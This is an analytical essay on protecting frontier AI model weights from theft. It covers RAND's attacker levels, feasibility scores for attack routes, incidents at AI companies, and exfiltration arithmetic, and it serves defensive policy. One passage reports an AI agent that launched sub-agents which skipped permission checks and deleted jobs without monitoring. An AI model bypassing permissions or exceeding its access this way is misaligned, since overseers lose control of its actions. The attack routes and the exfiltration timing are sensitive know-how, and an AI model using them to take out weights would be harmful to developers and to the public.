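Arnold relies largely on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. He also repeats its judgement that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including model weights. That is hard to reconcile with the absence of any publicly confirmed theft, unless the victims did not notice or did not tell anyone. His thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as plan strategically, rather than on who relies on it. A model with modest abilities that sorts patients in a hundred hospitals might therefore fall into his lightest category, even though stopping it could kill people.

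The nuclear comparison is also limited in another way. American rules make a nuclear operator defend against a defined group of attackers, but do not require it to build defences against an attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because that is the state's task. If even nuclear operators do not have to stop a hostile government alone, it is hard to see why an AI company should. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that foreign governments pose threats beyond what any single company can handle. It reports that experts from industry, government and civil society want the authorities to share classified intelligence with developers and to pay for protections that companies cannot justify commercially. Several of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to developers and governments and could profit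 from the recommendations, a conflict that the paper discloses. The calculation for Larkfield still supports the recommendations. Larkfield would gain $70 million a year from the storage, vetting and isolated network, which cost $210 million, and other people would get most of the benefit, so subsidising these measures could be as reasonable as ordering them.

### How much a lead of a few months is worth

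A thief gains little from stealing a closed model if anyone can soon download one just as good. The gap between closed and open-weight models is short. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models had taken to match closed models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

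The gap is probably longer for the abilities that make a theft dangerous. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Public tests may also understate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares them with private tests. But the paper warns that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should. Half a year is therefore a better guess than three months for an assessor worried about hacking.

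The difference matters in Larkfield's case. Suppose that the $9 billion of harm to outsiders would build up evenly over a year, but would stop once an equally good open-weight model appeared, because attackers would no longer need the stolen one. With a gap of 93 days, the theft would cause about $2.3 billion of that harm. Hardened storage would still be worth buying, but the vetting and the isolated network would cost $150 million and save only about $99 million. With a gap of six and a half months, they would save about $176 million and would again be worth buying. The objection therefore weakens the case for the most expensive protections, but there is still a case for better protection. The harm might also come early, while defenders were still repairing the flaws that the stolen model could find, in which case even a 93-day gap would allow a lot of it.

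These gaps compare released models, but a thief inside a developer's network could take an unreleased one, such as those researchers used to find weaknesses in encryption in late 2026. Copying also narrows the gaps. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, reports an estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington in July 2026, but nobody outside the company knows how much of its ability came from distillation, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. If the estimate is even half right, the gap is short partly because protection is weak, so the short gap is a poor reason to leave protection weak.

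*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt the value of stolen weights. If training costs stopped rising while the cost of running a model grew a hundredfold, a thief would avoid the training cost but still have to pay the larger cost of running the model. This would hold back a company that wanted to serve millions of users on stolen weights, especially in China, where chips are scarce. It would matter less to an intelligence service, which needs to run the model only on the targets it cares about.

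David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, considers even a short lead valuable. According to 80,000 Hours, he said America was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counted. In any case, the objection applies only to copying. A freely available rival model does not help a patient whose hospital runs a tampered model, or a bank whose prompts a spy has read.

### Security as protection from rivals

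Sacks is also among those who suspect that the leading developers talk about national security to get rid of competitors. He wrote in July that the closed laboratories, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate open-source competition. He was replying to Dean Ball, a policy writer whose critics treat him as a voice for OpenAI. Ball had predicted that the administration would create legal risk for users of Chinese open-weight models. Ball answered that he disliked the prospect but thought the dangers of releasing frontier weights were becoming too severe. Transformer reported the exchange.

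That month Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and others signed a letter in defence of open models, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did not (Fox Business, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). OpenAI signed later (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*), which is evidence against a united front opposing open models. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that free AI should be great for hardware. He also said that a world that relied on a single model would have a single point of attack, an argument that does not depend on his motives.

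The suspicion is reasonable, and a proposal can be tested by checking who would pay for it. A rule that makes OpenAI guard its own weights costs OpenAI money. A rule that bans a rival's open-weight model brings OpenAI customers, and the argument from losses to third parties does not support such a ban without separate evidence about that model. Even a rule about a company's own security can favour large firms, though. Larkfield's $230 million a year might bankrupt a start-up but be affordable for a market leader. The duty should therefore depend on how dangerous the model is and how much customers depend on it, so that a small company with a weak model and few dependent customers owes little.

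### Secrecy and power

Arnold has written at length about the harm that government secrecy does, and he admits the tension with his own proposal. If the methods for building a model became state secrets, an outside researcher might be unable to publish a flaw in them, and an employee who warned the public about a danger might be committing a crime. A few officials and executives would then decide what the public could know about a widely used technology.

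Members of Congress already complain that the administration is not open enough about AI security. In a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in August, senators asked the administration what public process and standards it used to decide that a model was too dangerous to release, export or sell to particular customers. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The same month, Khanna questioned the Commerce Department about its AI testing centre, which had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), a statement from the Democrats on his committee.

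Secrecy can also make security worse. Moore describes how banks hide their fraud losses and companies hide espionage, while security vendors exaggerate both. In 2009 AT&T's chief security officer told Congress that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year in profit. Moore thinks this was probably an extreme overestimate, but nobody had the data to correct it. Developers do need to hide network layouts, staff records and the details of flaws they have not yet fixed. They can safely publish what kind of attacker they aim to stop, who tested the defences, and how many serious incidents they had. Khanna's requests cover both kinds of information, so a developer could reasonably answer part of them in public and part in a closed session.

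### Leaving it to liability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology. They expect it to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and think society should make itself more resilient instead of restricting who has the models. Someone who agrees might add that courts can already make careless companies pay damages, and that a developer that expects to be held liable will protect itself. Arnold says that laboratories and their lobbyists, innovation-minded policymakers and some conservatives have similar confidence in companies' incentives. Moore gives them some support, warning that talk of a digital Pearl Harbor makes people think that only radical measures can help, when modest changes to incentives might achieve a good deal.

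Liability would improve on a contract that caps damages at a year's fees, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a court could make Larkfield pay for everyone's losses, but the company would go bankrupt at $3 billion. Hardened storage would then cost Larkfield $60 million and save it $120 million, so Larkfield would buy it. The vetting and the isolated network would cost $150 million and save it only $90 million, so Larkfield would still leave them out. The largest developers could pay far more than $3 billion, so for them this limit matters only in a disaster. A second weakness, which affects every case, is that claims are difficult to prove. A hospital whose records a hacker has encrypted would have to show that the hacker used Larkfield's model, that the copy was stolen, and that better security would have stopped the theft. Larkfield itself might not know that anyone had taken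 a copy.

Rules set in advance avoid those problems but have their own. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* points out that restricting how widely companies deploy AI does not control how well they defend it, so the rules have to deal with security directly. But *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes considerable uncertainty about which attacks on AI systems are feasible and which defences are effective, and suggests that regulators draw on the knowledge of national security agencies. A law that prescribed particular hardware could be out of date in two years, whereas one that named the kind of attacker a developer must withstand would let the developer change its defences as methods of attack changed.

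## Choosing the attacker a developer must withstand

A law or contract that requires a developer to withstand certain attackers has to describe how capable those attackers are. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), proposed the scale that officials, journalists and some developers now use for this.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels

The study sorts attackers into classes by the size of the operation they can mount. It defines each security level as the protection that would probably stop one of those classes.

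| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Examples | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| Criminal gang or insider | Ten experienced people, several months; or one insider with less money but real access | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
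| Routine state operation | 100 specialists, a year, with state infrastructure and legal cover | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

RAND (2024) estimates that each of the leading countries can run more than 100 routine state operations a year, so a government can target an AI company with one even if the company is not near the top of its list. If a model costs $300 million to train, a $10 million attempt to steal it is worth making at any chance of success above about 3%. The attempt actually costs the state less than $10 million, because it already owns most of the tools.

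The levels are cumulative. SL1 is mostly modern commercial software with sensible settings, and SL2 is good industry practice applied everywhere. At SL3 the developer assumes that one of its own staff may be hostile. At SL4 it relies on hardware instead of ordinary software at critical points, and at SL5 it keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using them. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach in 2024, and defines it cautiously as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

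RAND's lists of measures are benchmarks rather than a compliance regime, and they do not specify which level a given model needs. A later RAND study of industries such as nuclear power and chemicals found that a working regime needs capable leadership, security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Of these, the scale provides only a draft of the requirements. No institution is responsible for certifying developers at SL3, so any reported level is a judgement.

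The scale also covers only the theft of weights, not tampering, interruption or misuse of the API. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it to research secrets, the methods and code that would help a rival build a similar model. The paper keeps the same five attackers but gives research secrets their own levels, and it accepts that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research.

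### How experts judged what each attacker can do

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists and fourteen staff of frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights and asked how feasible each would be for each attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The experts then commented on draft scores they thought were wrong and debated some of the scores in workshops. These are a few of the results.

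| Method | Amateur | Opportunist | Gang or insider | Routine state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having many such flaws ready to use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
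| Picking up signals that hardware gives off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In RAND's example, a method that scores 1 for amateurs has a less than 20% chance of working for them, and its score of 5 for a top state means a more than 80% chance. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so these percentages are not the odds of losing the weights. If ten groups independently try a method that works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 89%.

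The scores helped determine which defences belong at which level. A defence enters the scale at the lowest level whose attacker scores more than 1 for the method it counters. For example, gangs score 1 for getting a spy hired and routine state operations score 3, so a company has to guard against planted job candidates from SL4 upwards.

The scale is more reliable at the bottom than at the top. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals, and about what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They disagreed about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. The scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than an average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The study puts the number of methods open only to states at eight in one place and about a dozen in another, and the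 table of scores shows at least nine.

AI has since made some of the attackers stronger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged in July 2026, but some attacks that once took a gang ten people and several months now take less. An Anthropic report covered by CyberScoop describes an intrusion linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters that went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that had misused its models, and rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in one six-month period and 56% in the next. The size of the rise is uncertain because the company used its own scoring system and could see only attackers who used its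 products.

The gangs' score of 2 for having many unknown flaws ready to exploit is probably the most outdated number in the table. A gang with a model as good at finding flaws as Claude Mythos would have a stock of flaws that only states could build up in 2024. An assessor should therefore treat SL3 as protection against the gangs of 2024 and ask what a developer has added since.

### The record of espionage and theft

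Attackers have broken into companies that took security seriously. In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010, hackers in China used targeted phishing messages to steal trade secrets from Google and other American companies, and they could alter Google's source code. The Lapsus$ group stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. RAND mentions both cases and adds that several American intelligence agencies have also suffered severe breaches.

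The confirmed cases at AI companies mostly involve research secrets and access rather than model weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The breach became public more than a year later, when the New York Times reported it.

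In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. The key let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it and said the contractors had not reached model weights or customer data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is' reading of the company's report.

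Model weights have leaked without any intrusion. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days someone had posted it online. In 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. RAND counts one of these cases, and arguably both, as the permanent leak of a model that was leading at the time. Ding, the labelling contractors and the people behind both leaks all started with some legitimate access. That supports spending on protection against insiders, on supplier security and on securing customers' copies, though such cases may also be easier to discover than thefts by a foreign intelligence service.

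RAND's insider is a person, but developers now give AI agents similar access. Anthropic's August report describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start others that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out from the deletion, because its monitoring did not cover the agents. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this. Nobody stole anything, but a criminal who had planted instructions for that agent could have used the same access without the monitoring detecting it.

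No theft of weights by an intruder has been publicly confirmed, but that is reassuring only if such a theft would probably become public. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a leading closed model. If the public would learn of 90% of such thefts, the lack of a confirmed one should lower that estimate to about 4%, but if it would learn of only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 26%.

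For states, the evidence fits the second assumption better. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the attacks they knew of from well-resourced states had never become public. The absence of stolen models on criminal markets is weaker evidence against theft by states than against theft by gangs. A gang would want to sell a stolen model or use it for extortion, while an intelligence service would have good reason to keep it to itself.

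### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately answered its questions. newmoney's Greek account of the article points out that the rating estimates how well the companies could resist an attack and does not mean that anyone has stolen a model.

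Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what defending against China would require. Rosen, now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told the Financial Times that reaching a higher level would slow the companies down and carry a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

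Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more", Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She was also one of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study. Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that doing so required continued cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI said protecting its models was a priority and that it used several layers of defence, some of which use AI, according to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*.

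The rating alone would be weak evidence. The accounts of the article do not say who did the assessments or which measures were missing. RAND's own experts also disagreed about what SL3 should include, so the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 may be a difference of opinion.

The evidence for Anthropic is better because the company has described its own limits. Its ASL-3 standard, an internal set of protections unrelated to RAND's numbering, is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to ai.rud.is, the August report excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of newly discovered flaws from the standard. Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. The report also lists ten security controls but blacks out caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

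Until May 2025, Anthropic's exclusion of insiders covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's record of changes. Anthropic then widened it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. RAND's example of an insider whom SL3 should stop is a senior member of the research team, who would surely count as sophisticated. A developer that excludes such people from its standard is not promising SL3, even if it keeps out criminals. This supports Rosen's judgement of Anthropic without relying on the newspaper's sources, but OpenAI has made no similar admission.

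The table compares Anthropic's position with policies that the other large developers published in 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so an assessor should check the latest version.

| Developer | Public position on theft of weights | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods | SL3 without much of its protection against insiders |
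| Google DeepMind | A recommended level for each dangerous ability | SL2 for help with mass-casualty attacks, rising to SL4 for automating AI research |
| OpenAI | Categories of controls for its more dangerous models | None named |
| Meta | Prevent theft of the most dangerous models as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable | None named |
| xAI | Stop a motivated attacker that is not a state | Roughly SL3 |

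These commitments are voluntary, and they are hard to compare because the companies describe different things. Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to criticise because it is the only one of the five that uses RAND's levels directly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, fairly objects that SL2 would not stop criminal gangs or insiders from stealing a model that could substantially help to cause mass casualties, but it can make this objection only because Google DeepMind named a level. Meta's condition that protection be commercially practicable leaves the decision to Meta, which will spend too little on security if it counts only its own losses. A buyer who compares Anthropic's admissions with a competitor's silence could easily conclude, without grounds, that the competitor is safer.

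### Choosing levels for Larkfield

Larkfield, the fictional developer, has to choose which attacker each of its functions must withstand. Suppose that for now it sells only to the banks and hospitals. Its model can find unknown software flaws, so a state already has a reason to steal it. By the calculation in the previous section, hardened storage, vetted staff and an isolated development network are worth their cost to society, while custom hardware and guarded sites are not. Larkfield should therefore meet SL3 in full and add the parts of SL4 that are worth their cost.

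The same level has to apply everywhere that Larkfield or anyone else keeps the full weights. A thief will go to the least protected copy, whether it is on a research computer or at the cloud provider that serves the hospitals. RAND scores the use of a less secure copy as a 5 for both classes of state attacker. Other functions can have different levels, since an attacker who wants to interrupt the service may not want the weights.

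When a defence ministry signs a contract with an AI developer, foreign intelligence services gain new reasons to break into the developer's systems. They might want to distort the ministry's spare-parts forecasts or learn which military units are short of equipment. Once inside, they may also steal the model's weights.

| Function | Banks and hospitals only | After the ministry joins |
|---|---|---|
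| Holding the weights, at every site | SL3 and parts of SL4 | SL4 in full |
| Approving and releasing new versions | Stop gangs and insiders | Stop routine state operations |
| Protecting customers' prompts and answers | Stop gangs and insiders | Stop routine state operations for the ministry's questions |
| Keeping the service running | Stop gangs | Stop gangs |
| Protecting research secrets | Level 3 | Level 3 |

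For functions that don't hold weights, the choice of attacker follows from the scores each customer received earlier. Gangs are the most likely to interrupt a hospital service, because they can demand money to restore it. The ministry doesn't affect that choice, because its own copy runs without Larkfield's servers. An altered model is more dangerous when a foreign army would benefit from the alteration. The research secrets stay at level 3, which is meant to stop industrial spies and insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company can probably reach that level while still working like a company.

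Protecting the weights is the largest cost the ministry adds for Larkfield. Custom hardware and guarded sites cost $400 million a year, so they are worth buying only if they lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion theft by at least four percentage points. Before the ministry arrived, they would have lowered it by only one. Suppose its arrival raises the chance to 8% without them and 3% with them. They would then save society $500 million a year, more than they cost, but would save Larkfield only $50 million. Larkfield would need another $350 million a year from the ministry or the government to make the purchase worthwhile.

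A cheaper option is for Larkfield to train a less capable model that forecasts demand for spare parts but cannot write attacks, and give the ministry that one. A thief would gain much less by copying it, so the ministry's site would no longer need the same level of security as the company's most dangerous weights, although it would still need strong protection against tampering. The hospitals could have a separate model for sorting referrals. Someone would have to test that the ability to write attacks was really absent.

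SL5 at the ministry's site would make little sense while other copies of the same weights stayed at SL4, since a thief could steal one of those instead. SL5 would become reasonable if the ministry had its own model, with abilities or secrets that existed nowhere else.

### What a company cannot do alone

Developers can fairly object that no company could reach SL5 by itself. RAND agrees that it would probably require help from national security agencies, and found in 2024 that nobody could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined attack by one of the most capable states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also refers to safeguards that are "difficult for one company to achieve alone".

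The objection doesn't excuse a developer for missing a lower security level. In 2024 RAND listed eight urgent measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them and starting insider-threat programmes. It thought most of them feasible within about a year. More than two years later, Anthropic was still excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it aimed to withstand. A company can do much of this work with its own money and managers, and a state offering help might reasonably ask it to do so first.

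A company cannot buy classified threat intelligence or the vetting a government can do. Larkfield can hire former intelligence officers, but it cannot intercept a foreign agency's communications or learn from an informant that the agency has chosen a target. A private employer can check references and criminal records, while a government can check an applicant against classified files and, where the law allows, ask about money, relatives and foreign contacts. Counter-intelligence officers can also follow a suspected spy, recruit him as a double agent or arrest him. The company's main option is to dismiss him, and his handlers would then know they need a replacement.

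IFP, in a proposal from people who helped to create RAND's scale, calls for a national programme to provide these things. The White House would coordinate defence, commerce, energy and intelligence agencies over two to three years. Intelligence agencies would report regularly on threats to AI systems and speed up security clearances for key staff, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would help to design screening for people with sensitive access. Every quarter, teams from the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insider credentials, methods that commercial testers cannot fully imitate.

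The most expensive part is a data centre built to SL5. IFP wants a feasibility study first, then small prototypes that run finished models but don't train new ones, and then full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. That is at least ten times what RAND's strongest attacker can spend on one operation, though the same site could protect many models against many attempts. The government would own the sites, and partnerships would operate them the way contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

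Two or three years looks optimistic for the whole programme, because each stage depends on the one before. RAND suggested in 2024 that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. A smaller site may be possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that developers could already use proven technology to build one for running models, if its users accepted limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. A defence ministry might accept those conditions, but they would not suit Larkfield's banks, whose agents need to reach outside systems all day.

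IFP says it aims to give the country the option of SL5, without obliging developers to use it. This is a sensible response to uncertainty about how dangerous models will become, because nobody can build the facilities in the weeks after a dangerous model appears. The option is still expensive if nobody ever needs it, which is a reason to pay for the study and the prototypes before committing to the full-scale sites.

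Closer cooperation would also give the government more power over the developer. If the state owned the building where the model was kept, officials would decide who could enter, and in a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic they could lock a company out of its own model. An engineer who lost a security clearance would lose the job, perhaps without learning why. Hospitals abroad might stop trusting a model kept in an American government facility. RAND's scale does not cover these risks, because it is based on attacks by a foreign state working in secret. RAND notes that developers have a much harder task in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

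The state has also failed at times to protect its secrets. The NSA and the CIA have both lost hacking tools, despite using the kind of vetting and isolation that SL5 would require.

These dangers are smallest when a government helps without taking ownership, for example by warning Larkfield about a spy or testing its defences. IFP says each of its proposals would be useful by itself. The terms of any testing should forbid testers from keeping copies of the weights or using what they learn for any other purpose, and should let a court or a legislative committee check that they comply. Larkfield's model for sorting hospital referrals would not justify government ownership, which needs a much stronger case, such as a model so dangerous that even a routine state operation against it must not succeed.

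## Protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

Larkfield plans to protect its weights to the same standard everywhere, so it has to know where every copy is. A thief needs only one complete copy, and a developer usually has more copies than one would expect from its list of products.

### Where the weights are

During training, thousands of chips each hold part of the model in memory. The training software regularly saves the full set of weights to storage as a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model. The researchers who write the training code and the engineers who run the cluster can access the checkpoints. So can software, including AI agents that staff run on the cluster and third-party code in the training programs. If the developer rents the machines, the owner's technicians have physical access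 to them.

After training, the developer moves the weights to central storage, makes backups and starts producing new versions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training the model, running it, fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose) and studying what happens inside the network (interpretability research).

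A security assessment limited to a developer's products would miss other models that would interest a thief more. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, so a thief would not need to remove them. In August the company disclosed a stronger internal model that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

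To serve customers, the developer loads the weights onto many more machines, which process text from strangers. A flaw in the serving software could let one of those strangers run code on a machine that holds the weights. Customers can buy Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic offers Claude Gov on two further Amazon networks, for secret and top secret work. The four ways of buying Opus 4.6 may involve fewer than four sets of copies, because a cloud company can resell a model that runs elsewhere. For each one, the assessor has to ask whose machines hold the weights and whose staff can log in to them.

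### RAND's 38 attack routes

The 38 routes to the weights that Nevo and colleagues listed for RAND fall into nine categories.

| Category | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting flaws in software, whether or not its maker knows about them |
| Misusing real credentials | Deceiving staff, guessing passwords or finding keys that someone left exposed |
| Undermining access control | Defeating the login or encryption system itself |
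| Going around the main defences | Finding a wrongly configured system, a less protected copy or a weaker way to log in |
| Routes specific to AI | Attacking machine-learning software, or copying the model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Reaching isolated networks, tapping cables or picking up signals from hardware |
| Physical access | Getting to the machines by stealth or by force |
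| Supply chain | Compromising a supplier of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | Bribing, blackmailing or planting employees |

Much of this list has little to do with hacking in the usual sense, so a developer that spends its whole budget on software security leaves several categories of attack almost unaddressed. Most of these routes only give an attacker access to the weights. The attacker still has to copy out a very large file, so controls on removing data can help against many of them.

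The cheapest way to protect model weights is to keep fewer copies of them. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one is about 18% with 20 copies and about 5% with five. In practice, thieves look for the weakest copy, so removing a badly guarded one reduces the risk more than removing an average one. Many researchers do not need their own copy, because they can send experiments to a central system that returns the results and keeps the weights. A developer still needs backups, and it needs copies at more than one site so that its service keeps running if one site fails.

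### Ten controls at Anthropic

The ten security controls that ai.rud.is lists from Anthropic's August 2026 report are the same ten that the February report explains. The last column of the table gives the most obvious gap in each kind of control, though Anthropic may not have that gap.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down any large transfer out of sensitive systems | Small files, and drives that someone carries out |
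| Approval by a second employee | Stops one person, or one stolen account, from getting access alone | Two people working together, or an approver who does not read the request |
| Software allow-list | Lets only approved programs run on staff computers | Flaws in the approved programs |
| Hardware security keys | Require a physical key that works only with the genuine login page | An intruder who takes over the computer after login |
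| Approved devices | Let only company-managed computers log in to systems with weights | An intruder already on one of those computers |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Block attempts to save weights outside the protected area | An administrator who can change the rule |
| Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | Makes a stolen session expire quickly | Anything that takes less than an hour |
| Network separation | Keeps an intruder in one system from moving to a more sensitive one | Connections that staff need for their work |
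| Central monitoring | Collects records and flags unusual patterns | Activity that nobody records |
| Network location checks | Reject sensitive commands from outside approved networks, even with a valid password | An intruder working from inside |

The controls give more protection together than the last column suggests. An intruder who stole a powerful account would have an hour before it expired. At 100 megabits a second, they could copy 45 gigabytes in that time, less than a twentieth of a one-terabyte model.

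Approval by a second employee depends more on people's habits than any other control does. Anthropic's employees are supposed to check any command that Claude proposes to run on their computers, unless they have allowed it in advance. The company found that this review is weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thinks people stop being careful because nearly all the commands are harmless. An engineer may well become careless in the same way when approving a colleague's hundredth request for access.

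The February report also defines the "sophisticated insiders" whom Anthropic's standard does not claim to protect against. They are insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition applies regardless of skill, so the excluded group includes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Requiring a second person's approval should still hinder these employees, but Anthropic does not claim that it is enough.

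Outsiders cannot tell how well the ten controls work. In February, Anthropic marked only one redaction in the list, in the item about approval by a second employee, and gave public safety as the reason. In the August version, it redacted caveats on six controls. Anthropic has good reason to keep weaknesses from thieves, but it could show the six caveats to a large customer or an independent examiner under a confidentiality agreement. The list also omits staff vetting, confidential computing and any limit on the number of copies of the weights. Anthropic calls the listed controls only "notable", so it may have others, and an assessor should ask about them.

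### The limit on outgoing data

A model's size helps the defender because a larger file takes longer to copy out. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a good home connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. Anthropic describes its own models as "multi-terabyte", so they would take longer.

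This simple sum leaves out several things that a thief could do, and some of them change the result a great deal.

| What the thief does | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the whole file over one connection | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Compresses it to half the size | 11 hours | 46 days |
| Compresses it and uses ten connections at once | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
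| Sends the whole file but uses 1% of one connection, to avoid notice | 93 days | 25 years |

Storing each weight in half a byte makes a model slightly worse but still useful, so a developer should expect a thief to compress the file. Parallel connections matter more than compression, because a limit on each machine does little if the thief can use hundreds of machines. The developer therefore has to limit the total data leaving the protected area. The limit also needs monitoring, as the bottom row shows. A thief who fills the connection will finish in days or weeks if nobody is watching, but may never finish if forced to hide among normal traffic.

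After 93 days the developer may already have released a better model, though the stolen one could still find flaws in old software.

A developer cannot set the limit very low. One megabit a second carries about 125,000 characters, or some 20,000 words, each second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a service with millions of users. The calculation also assumes that the file leaves over a network. The limit would not stop an employee from copying a terabyte to a pocket-sized drive in under an hour and walking out with it.

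Whether the limit is a software setting or part of the hardware also matters, because an intruder who gains administrator access can change a setting. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a physical limit at the boundary, which would keep working "even if other security measures fail".

### Watching the people with access

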